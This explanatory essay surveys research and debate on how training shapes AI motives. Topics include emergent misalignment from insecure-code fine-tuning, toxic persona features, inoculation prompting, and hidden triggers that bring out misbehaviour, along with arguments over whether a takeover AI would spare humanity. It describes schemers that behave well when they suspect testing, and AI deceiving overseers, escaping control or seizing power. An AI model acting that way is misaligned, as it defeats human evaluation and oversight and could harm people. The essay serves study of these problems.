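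Companies also test a model before releasing it, and change the training if they dislike the results. This second filter works against reward-seekers, because testers can expose them by offering a reward for bad behaviour. It works less well against schemers, which have a reason to pass. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, since a schemer would then behave well too.

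One reader of the proposal objected that counting goals is not a valid argument without a discussion of which functions neural networks favour. The parody about memorising relied on the same point. Another reader noted that companies shape motives largely through text, for example by having a model write its own training examples about its character, and that this is hard to fit into a scheme built around reward. Mallen answered that such methods could count as a complicated form of selection.

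A 2026 follow-up clarified that the whole difficulty arises because different motives can produce identical behaviour in training, and that identifying the motive is useful for predicting what an AI will do elsewhere. It also acknowledged that the model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, which might be the main influence on them. AIs that share memories and learn while in use may also develop something like a culture, and their motives could then keep changing after training ends.

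### A lesson in bad code

Researchers have run experiments in which a narrow motive and a broad one both fit the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that normally behaves well, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The users in the examples hadn't asked for the holes and weren't told about them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

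The rate depends on the questions. The model gave bad answers 20% of the time to eight selected questions and 6% of the time to 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The effect largely disappeared when the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't appear with secure code.

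A model that writes bad code but is otherwise decent would fit the 6,000 examples perfectly, and so would a model that is malicious in general. The examples can't favour either one, so the difference has to come from the starting model or from the way training changes it. Most people would have expected the model to learn only to write bad code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the result came out found it highly unexpected. The paper also reports the effect in three families of models, including in a model with only half a billion parameters, and after a very small change to a model's weights. Still, most of GPT-4o's answers stayed harmless, so it would be wrong to say that training had simply made it malicious.

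Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that Soligo and colleagues found the broad solution easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability, which may explain why models learn it. Zhang's team tried to get around this by training one model on risky financial advice under several schedules for the size of each training step. They hoped to find a run that learned the advice as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They tested only one model and one set of data, so a narrow solution may exist that other methods would find.

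Zhang and colleagues also checked how much the starting model matters. Some questions bring out far worse answers than others, and in two large sets of questions, the pattern after the harmful training had a correlation of about 0.3 with the pattern in the original pre-trained model. The model's internal activity on a question, measured before the harmful training, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were. The prior and the choice of training data therefore both matter, since different data led to bad answers on different questions.

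Several groups think the model already contains something like a malicious character, and that the bad examples only bring it out. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that they could use to turn the misbehaviour up or down. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did similar work on four other models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). By strengthening a single pattern of this kind, they made well-behaved models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

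Nadaf tested the idea in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the relevant activity, he had the model process the same text twice, once after being told that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once after being told that the speaker was cautious. The difference in activity therefore reflected who was supposed to be speaking. When he removed that part of the activity throughout the harmful training, bad answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size made no difference. When he added that part to a model that had never had the harmful training, up to 45.4% of its answers were bad.

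These are large effects, but removing the activity also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf didn't get a model that had learned only the narrow lesson. The model's developers had also already trained it to follow instructions, which leaves open where the structure came from. Contrary to the usual account, the model trained on insecure code gave bad answers to 1.8% to 5.2% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the supposedly harmless version with the security course.

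There are other reasons for caution. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training, which would not require the model to adopt a villainous character. This account fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that even highly upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a website made a model somewhat worse, though the most downvoted answers did more damage. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples, but most of the apparent recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) says that the reason narrow data generalises so broadly "remains contested", and cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored identical answers.

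### Asking for the bad behaviour

If the training examples act as evidence about what sort of character is writing, changing that evidence should change what the model learns. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* by rewriting the training prompts to ask for the behaviour they didn't want. For instance, when the training data contained code that worked only on the tests provided, the new prompt asked for such code. In four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of what they were supposed to learn. The prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training worked best.

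Filter strengths make this less surprising. Suppose a malicious character would slip a security hole into code half the time without being asked, and a helpful character would do so 1% of the time. Each example favours the malicious character by 50 to 1. If that character starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, two independent examples raise it to 71%. But if the user asks for insecure code, both characters might supply it 90% of the time, so the example favours neither. A third character, careless with code but otherwise decent, would also leave a hole half the time without being asked, so no number of these examples could distinguish it from the malicious one.

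In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a general account from this reasoning. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, training on an example of the Assistant saying something makes the model more like the sort of character who would say it. They compare inoculation to a school play, where a child praised for playing a bully learns to act rather than to bully.

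If they are right, the range of motives an AI might end up with is much smaller and more familiar than the range across all possible minds. Most of the alternatives to the intended motive would come from people, fictional characters and imagined AIs, many of whom are kind. Developers could also change the prior directly. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the early training data made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse. But the characters a model learns also include villains, and training on 6,000 examples of bad code was enough to make a model act like one some of the time.

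Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. They accept that the underlying model may have aims of its own and only play the Assistant, but they also describe an alternative in which the model is more like a neutral machine for running simulations. They attribute many of the odd things assistants do, such as insisting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to a model that tries to portray a humanlike character but lacks the skill. They may well be right, though Trapaucius explained disobedient children in the same way. Unlike him, they say what would count against their account, such as an assistant whose words turned out to serve some purpose outside the character, like sending coded messages.

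Inoculation also leaves behind some misbehaviour that a prompt can bring out. In a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues report that models trained this way on insecure code behaved well by default but misbehaved readily when told "You are evil". The instruction "You write insecure code" had the same effect to some degree.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such leftovers systematically. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, but when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

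In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. When it was told to put its answer in a piece of Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure. A model trained on 10,000 good conversations after the bad code could also pass the standard test and still misbehave when a question resembled the code. The OpenAI team had found that small amounts of harmless data could reverse emergent misalignment. Dubiński's results suggest that some of those reversals may hold only for questions that look like the harmless data.

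The good conversations filter out models that misbehave in conversation, but not a model that behaves well in conversation and badly near code, because that model passes as easily as a good one. Some of the interventions were still useful, because they reduced misbehaviour even with the cues present. These studies mostly trained models to imitate written examples. When the examples came from the model itself, or included its reasoning, inoculation left less misbehaviour, though still some.

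### Breeding people for friendliness

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which shaped people only for leaving descendants yet produced people who use contraception. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that this analogy is weak because developers can shape training deliberately, and he prefers a comparison to animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully and never stopped, he thinks it would plausibly fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He calls this conclusion much more tentative than the one people draw from evolution.

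An essay that defends the same comparison, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, uses dogs as its example. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of a stress hormone and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and those that do were mostly bred for aggression. The essay adds that training has advantages over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while training adjusts every weight in the direction that helps. A dog's genes also contain no concept of what people want from a dog, whereas a language model can describe in some detail what its developers want. The essay concedes that this doesn't guarantee the model will act on that description.

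Belyaev's farm foxes give Christiano limited support, since breeders who tested for tameness got tameness. But they tested directly for the trait they wanted. A member of staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered Christiano's argument with the example of tigers. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them bright orange to humans. Bulldogs have the shape their breeders chose, but they also have trouble breathing. The staff member expects the same problem with AI, but worse, because a breeder starts with a known creature, such as a dog or a human, that varies in fairly predictable ways.

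A commenter replied that neural networks are strongly biased toward simple functions, so they don't vary freely in every way that training leaves unchecked. The commenter thought the harder problem was knowing which data would imply the behaviour people want. The commenter added that training differs from breeding because developers can specify billions of examples, and that no one has bred a dog to speak English. The staff member accepted that the bias toward simplicity was real, but doubted that it was strong enough to remove the problem.

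Breeding is a better analogy than natural selection for how developers direct training, because they choose what to reward, look at the results and try again. It is less clear that they share the breeder's head start. People are already fairly friendly, so Christiano's breeders would begin with a high prior, as Belyaev did with foxes that were already partly tame. Whether AI developers do too depends on how much of a model's later behaviour comes from characters in human writing, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a good deal of it does.

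Natural selection is the better analogy for what happens when circumstances change. People evolved to like sugar and sex because both led to descendants in the environment where our ancestors lived. Once people had more options, they found ways to get what they liked without having descendants. An AI that becomes far more capable will also have options that it never had in training. Christiano doubts that the change has to be sudden, because developers can keep training a system as it improves. That would help as long as they can still see what they are selecting for. Belyaev's breeders could test whether a fox was tame by putting a hand in its cage, but developers can't safely give an AI the power to resist them to see what it would do.

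## Does a broader target, such as a little kindness, change the answer?

Broadening a prediction can make it more likely to come true, even if the filter stays the same. Partway through the debate, Trapaucius argues that many possible minds are similar to korrigible ones, and that plenty of those would also hand over nine-tenths of their metals. Klurl replies that this is like waiting for the Shakespeare generators to produce any play whose first act has the same plot as one of Shakespeare's. That would happen far sooner than producing the exact text, but still not within the age of the universe.

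Klurl is right about the generators. At 3.1 bits a character, they have a chance of about 1 in 2⁶²⁰⁰⁰ of producing any particular first act of 20,000 characters. At one bit a character, there are about 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ sensible English passages of that length, so the generators' chance of producing sensible English of any kind, whatever its plot, is around 1 in 2⁴²⁰⁰⁰. But a modern language model writes sensible English nearly every time, so the chance of hitting even a broad target depends on the process.

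### What widening buys

When several outcomes count as success, the probability of success is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose again that there are 1,001 equally weighted outcomes, that n of them now count as the target, and that the filter favours each of those by a strength of s over each of the rest. Then

posterior odds of target = s × n ÷ (1,001 − n)

| Outcomes that count as success | Filter strength needed for even odds |
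|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 99 |
| 91 | 10 |
| 501 | about 1 |

A target with ten times the prior probability needs a filter only about a tenth as strong to be equally likely. Klurl's filter of strength 10, which gave korrigibility alone a 1% chance, would give even odds to a target of 91 outcomes. With a target of 501 outcomes, Trapaucius would need almost no filter to get even odds.

How much a broader target helps depends on how often mutation reaches the added outcomes, not on how many there are. A thousand variants of korrigibility that mutation almost never reaches would add almost nothing. The added outcomes also have to pass the filter. If Trapaucius widens his target from one outcome to ten, his chance of success is 9.2% if the nine added outcomes pass as often as korrigibility, but 1.9% if they pass only as often as the ordinary competitors.

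A broader target can also include a competing outcome that passes the filter equally well, so that this competitor no longer limits the target's probability. If Trapaucius decided that love, imitation and respect were close enough to korrigibility, his most troublesome competitor would count as a success. But he wants iridium, and a loving child might not give him any. One reader of the dialogue thought that if a robot proved it had created humanity, then asked for a tenth of the iridium and some changes to people's values, it would get some iridium and a few volunteers. That seems plausible, but it is much less than nine-tenths of everything.

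### A trillionth part of kindness

In 2023, a blog post by Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, set off a long argument about a much broader target. Soares wrote that he would be happy with a future full of strange artificial minds enjoying themselves in ways he couldn't understand. He feared a future with nobody in it to enjoy anything. He thought people were wrong to expect that any intelligent being would come to care about the welfare of others, since that concern is itself a human value. In one of his parables, humans meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The drones say they would like to kill everyone and take their resources, but humanity is too powerful, so they offer to trade.

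Paul Christiano agreed that such values don't arise automatically. He objected to a further idea he found in Soares's writing, that an AI which took over would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms. For this argument, he defined kindness as caring about whatever weak creatures happen to exist and helping them get what they want, and he measured it by the share of its resources that a mind would spend this way. He thought humans would collectively spend well over a millionth. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, though a trillionth might already be enough to leave a small species in peace.

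Christiano argued that a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to include a kind one. If it has N independent preferences, and each has a probability q of being kind, then

probability of at least one kind preference = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With 1,000 independent preferences and a q of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one is kind is 63%. With a q of 1 in a million, it is only 0.1%. If the preferences all have a single source, so that they are kind or unkind together, the probability stays at q however many there are.

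Christiano also thought that selection would have little effect on so small a trait. A mind that gives up a trillionth of its resources loses almost nothing to its rivals, so neither evolution nor training would do much to remove the habit. Whether a mind is kind then depends on the prior, that is, on which preferences tend to arise by accident in brains or neural networks. He said he had no idea when evolved life would be kind, and asked why others were so sure.

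By the same calculation, a mind with a thousand independent preferences also has a thousand chances to want something cruel, or to want to change humans into something it likes better. Christiano deliberately left out spite because he was answering only the claim that AI would be indifferent. His argument therefore makes total indifference less likely without making a good outcome likely. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

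### Ten reasons why people are kind

Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to a list of contingencies. In Christiano's summary, humans needed to trade favours, couldn't track every favour and family tie exactly, lived among allies, used empathy to model one another, and so on for about ten items. Christiano took Yudkowsky to conclude that aliens might have a 5% chance of being kind and AI systems almost none.

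Whether a long list makes kindness unlikely depends on how its items combine. If kindness needs all ten, and each has an independent chance of one half, the chance of getting the full set is 1 in 1,024. Christiano thought that each item adds some kindness. In that case, other species will have ten different accidents, and if the contributions are independent and similar in size, the total will vary between species about a third as much, relative to its average, as a single item would. No item on the list seems indispensable, which favours Christiano's view, but nobody has a list for another species to compare it with.

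He thought it was easy to write a similar list for AI. Developers train AI systems to please people and appear kind, and the systems learn by imitating humans, many of whom are kind. The one opposing argument he found compelling was that evolution shaped people while they were fairly stupid, whereas training continues as an AI gets smarter and could eventually remove a kindness that served no purpose. He replied that this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage in training.

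The exchange persuaded at least one reader that the chance of evolved aliens being kind was somewhat higher than 5%. That reader still doubted that an AI would come to value kindness before it was able to take over, even if it understood the concept and behaved kindly.

### Which kindness?

Soares's main reply was that Christiano's target was narrower than it looked. There are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of a weak creature, and some of them ruin it. An AI might grant everyone's wishes and leave only the most careful people alive and well. If it set out to satisfy a baby's preferences, it might not let the baby grow up. An AI could go by what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would want after long reflection, and Soares thought that only a small part of this range led to good outcomes.

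He even doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. If he could satisfy the preferences of all fish for five dollars, he might do it, but not if the same five dollars could help the fish grow into beings who understood friendship. A mind won't spend even a trillionth of its resources on one thing if it can spend them on something similar that it likes better. Another commenter worried that an AI might be kind to some idealised version of humanity instead of the people who exist.

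Christiano answered by imagining a weaker species that can communicate clearly. Its members hear that humans are coming and wonder whether the humans will murder them all. One says that the humans have nothing to gain from killing them and seem to care a little about being nice. Another says that the humans will insist on improvements as bad as murder. Christiano thought the first speaker was more sensible, because most people would try something else if they found that their help was unwelcome. Avoiding mass murder also doesn't require a perfect theory of what the other creatures would want on reflection.

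Soares was asking how likely an AI is to give people a future they would endorse after careful thought, while Christiano was asking how likely it is to leave them alive. The second outcome is at least as likely as the first, provided the endorsed future has living people in it. Soares said the conversation had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them in some direction it preferred, and he accepted that the argument supported giving this possibility a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. He hadn't tried to quantify his confidence that people would simply die, and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

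### What one species can tell us

Christiano relied heavily on the human example. As Soares restated Christiano's view, having seen kindness once, we should start with a chance of about 50% that it will turn up again, and arguments about human peculiarities could lower that to perhaps 10%, but not to 0.1%.

One example can change the estimate that much for someone who starts out very unsure. Suppose we have no idea how common kindness is among civilisations, and spread our belief evenly over the orders of magnitude from 1 in a trillion to nearly all. Before we see any civilisation, the chance that a given one is kind is about 3.6%. After we see one kind civilisation, the chance that the next is kind rises to 50%, because the example is strong evidence against the hypotheses on which kindness is very rare. Someone who was certain that kindness occurs once in a trillion civilisations would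 not change their estimate at all.

This calculation treats humanity as a random draw from civilisations. Christiano defended this assumption by noting that every species that builds AI will wonder whether the AI will be kind, even if the species itself is not kind. Asking whether aliens like art would be different, since humans would ask that because they happen to like art themselves. An AI, however, is produced by training, so the human example is evidence about it only to the extent that training resembles evolution.

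*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the argument that human-level intelligence can't be very hard to produce, since blind evolution produced it. The paper compares the hypothesis that most planets with life develop human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved there. If the universe is large enough for a civilisation to appear somewhere even under the second hypothesis, the observation "evolution made us" has a pass rate of 1 under both, so its strength between them is zero bits.

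Philosophers disagree about this conclusion. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist, and the figure remains zero. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence also favours hypotheses on which there are more observers, so the optimistic hypothesis would gain a factor of around 10¹⁰⁰⁰, or 3,300 bits, before we considered any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people object to settling the question on such nearly a priori grounds.

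Other evidence avoids this difficulty. If a trait evolved several times, including in lineages that never produced anyone who could ask the question, our existence didn't guarantee all those cases. Shulman and Bostrom use such repeated evolution, and the timing of events in Earth's history, to rule out many specific accounts of why intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve. But they find that the record is still consistent with intelligence being that hard to evolve for some other reason, unless one accepts the self-indication assumption.

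Klurl draws a more careful conclusion from the existence of machines than the people Shulman and Bostrom were answering. He argues that someone must have built the first machines, probably creatures of flesh, so Trapaucius's proof that fleshlings can't build advanced technology must contain an error. One success refutes a claim of impossibility, however rare success is. Trapaucius has better evidence about how common intelligence is than any human does, because he seeded a planet without knowing how it would turn out and came back to find toolmakers. Unless he had seeded a great many others and forgotten them, that counts strongly against the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ hypothesis, but it isn't evidence about what the toolmakers want.

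### Filters on spacefaring aliens

Christiano's question about aliens might have a more definite answer if asked only about those that settle space, since they have passed more filters. Maxime Riché, who studies what alien civilisations imply for priorities on Earth, reviewed the filters and concluded that these aliens' values probably vary less than people assume.

Riché describes seven successive races. The competitors are, in order, kinds of biochemistry, planets, species, regions, countries, companies, and the individuals with the most influence over a civilisation's first superintelligent AI. He distinguishes strong races, in which only the leader survives, from mild ones, which eliminate perhaps three-quarters, half or a quarter of the competitors. Those proportions correspond to 2, 1 and 0.4 bits of selection. Seven races that each eliminated half would leave 1 competitor in 128. Riché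 doesn't estimate how strong any of the races is, and says his review leaves out the arguments against his conclusion.

Even strong races needn't favour kindness. If carbon-based life always beats its rivals, that narrows the possible chemistry of spacefaring aliens but doesn't necessarily affect their morals. Riché also suggests that the individuals who win the last race are likely to seek power or status, so that race probably doesn't select for kindness.

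Riché's better evidence for shared values comes from the mechanisms that produce cooperation. Creatures anywhere may gain by helping relatives, returning favours, protecting a reputation and punishing those who take without contributing. Civilisations that can't cooperate may also destroy themselves with nuclear or biological weapons before they reach space, though he thinks such disasters are a much weaker filter than the races.

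Most of these mechanisms reward good treatment of relatives or of those who can return a favour or retaliate, but the kindness Christiano describes is towards creatures who can do neither. The Ant Queen's drones would easily pass a filter for trade and reciprocity, because they trade with humans as long as humans are too strong to kill. Such a filter leads to kindness to the weak only if the habit of cooperation extends to creatures with nothing to offer, as it does to some extent in people. How often that happens elsewhere again depends on priors.

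### Klurl's good guesses

The commenter who thought both Constructors were overconfident pointed out that Klurl had guessed "love" and "respect" without ever having seen a fleshling, and was roughly right. The commenter took this as a reason to doubt that the space of likely motives is vast.

Suppose a careful reasoner would guess this well half the time in a narrow space, but only once in a thousand times in a vast one. A successful guess would then favour the narrow space by 500 to 1. But Yudkowsky already knew what humans are like when he wrote the guesses. Klurl's success was certain to appear in the story whichever kind of space evolution searches, so it provides zero bits of evidence about which kind it is, just as our own existence provides none about which of the two hypotheses about intelligence is right. Another reader suggested that Klurl should also have made some funny wrong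 guesses, such as that humans would feel compelled to act out their ancestors' behaviour. With a mixed record, readers would at least have been less tempted to credit him with foresight.

The objection is stronger when it rests on Klurl's reasoning about shared genes, which applies to any evolved creatures that raise their young. But the "care for relatives" that this reasoning predicts is a very broad target, covering both a wolf's attachment to her pups and a human family's quarrels over an inheritance. If half of the minds that selection might plausibly produce fit the description, guessing it correctly provides only one bit of information. Specifying how such a mind responds to a stranger in a spaceship would take many more. Love resembles korrigibility mainly in how children treat their parents, but Trapaucius needs these creatures to treat him that way too.

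### Motives that need not be human

People have proposed other broad targets for AI besides kindness. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith asks whether an AI with strange motives could still be safe. He is answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligent AI's strange, tangled motives to lead it to take over and remake the world into something worthless to people. Carlsmith wrote the piece shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, though he was speaking for himself.

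Carlsmith suspects that they may be right about the strangeness. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing long-term goals with enormous power must have exactly the right goals, and he doesn't think current methods can hit a target that small. He wants developers to aim instead for AI that follows instructions and turns down any chance to go rogue, meaning to deceive its overseers, escape their control or seize power.

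An AI could refuse for many reasons, such as something like a sense of honour, a rule against certain actions, or an aversion with no human counterpart. Any of these would do, as long as it produced a refusal whenever the AI actually had a dangerous option. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for practical use even though they misclassify some specially altered pictures that a person would recognise. The target is wide because it leaves most of the AI's motives open and requires nothing of them in situations that never arise.

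How much a broader target helps depends on the combined probability of all the motives it accepts, and Carlsmith has some evidence that this probability is substantial. Fairly simple training has produced AI systems that mostly behave well, including in situations somewhat unlike their training. He complains that pessimists count each strange failure as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the many ordinary successes as evidence against it. If the filter lets through both failures and successes, both should be counted.

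But a broad target still has to include the cases that matter. An AI with some long-term goal might find a harmful plan that its aversions don't quite rule out. An AI that behaves well in training could also be pretending. And alien motives make it harder to predict what a system will do the first time it has a real opportunity to take power. Carlsmith grants all of this, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives to keep AI systems smarter than people from taking such opportunities. He is hopeful mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers find a better arrangement before anyone has to trust more powerful ones.

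He makes an exception to his tolerance for strangeness in the next essay of the series, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which argues that it is important for AIs to do philosophy in a human-like way. Soares's baby example shows one reason this might matter. An AI that wants to help still has to decide what counts as help, and it could get that wrong without disobeying an instruction.
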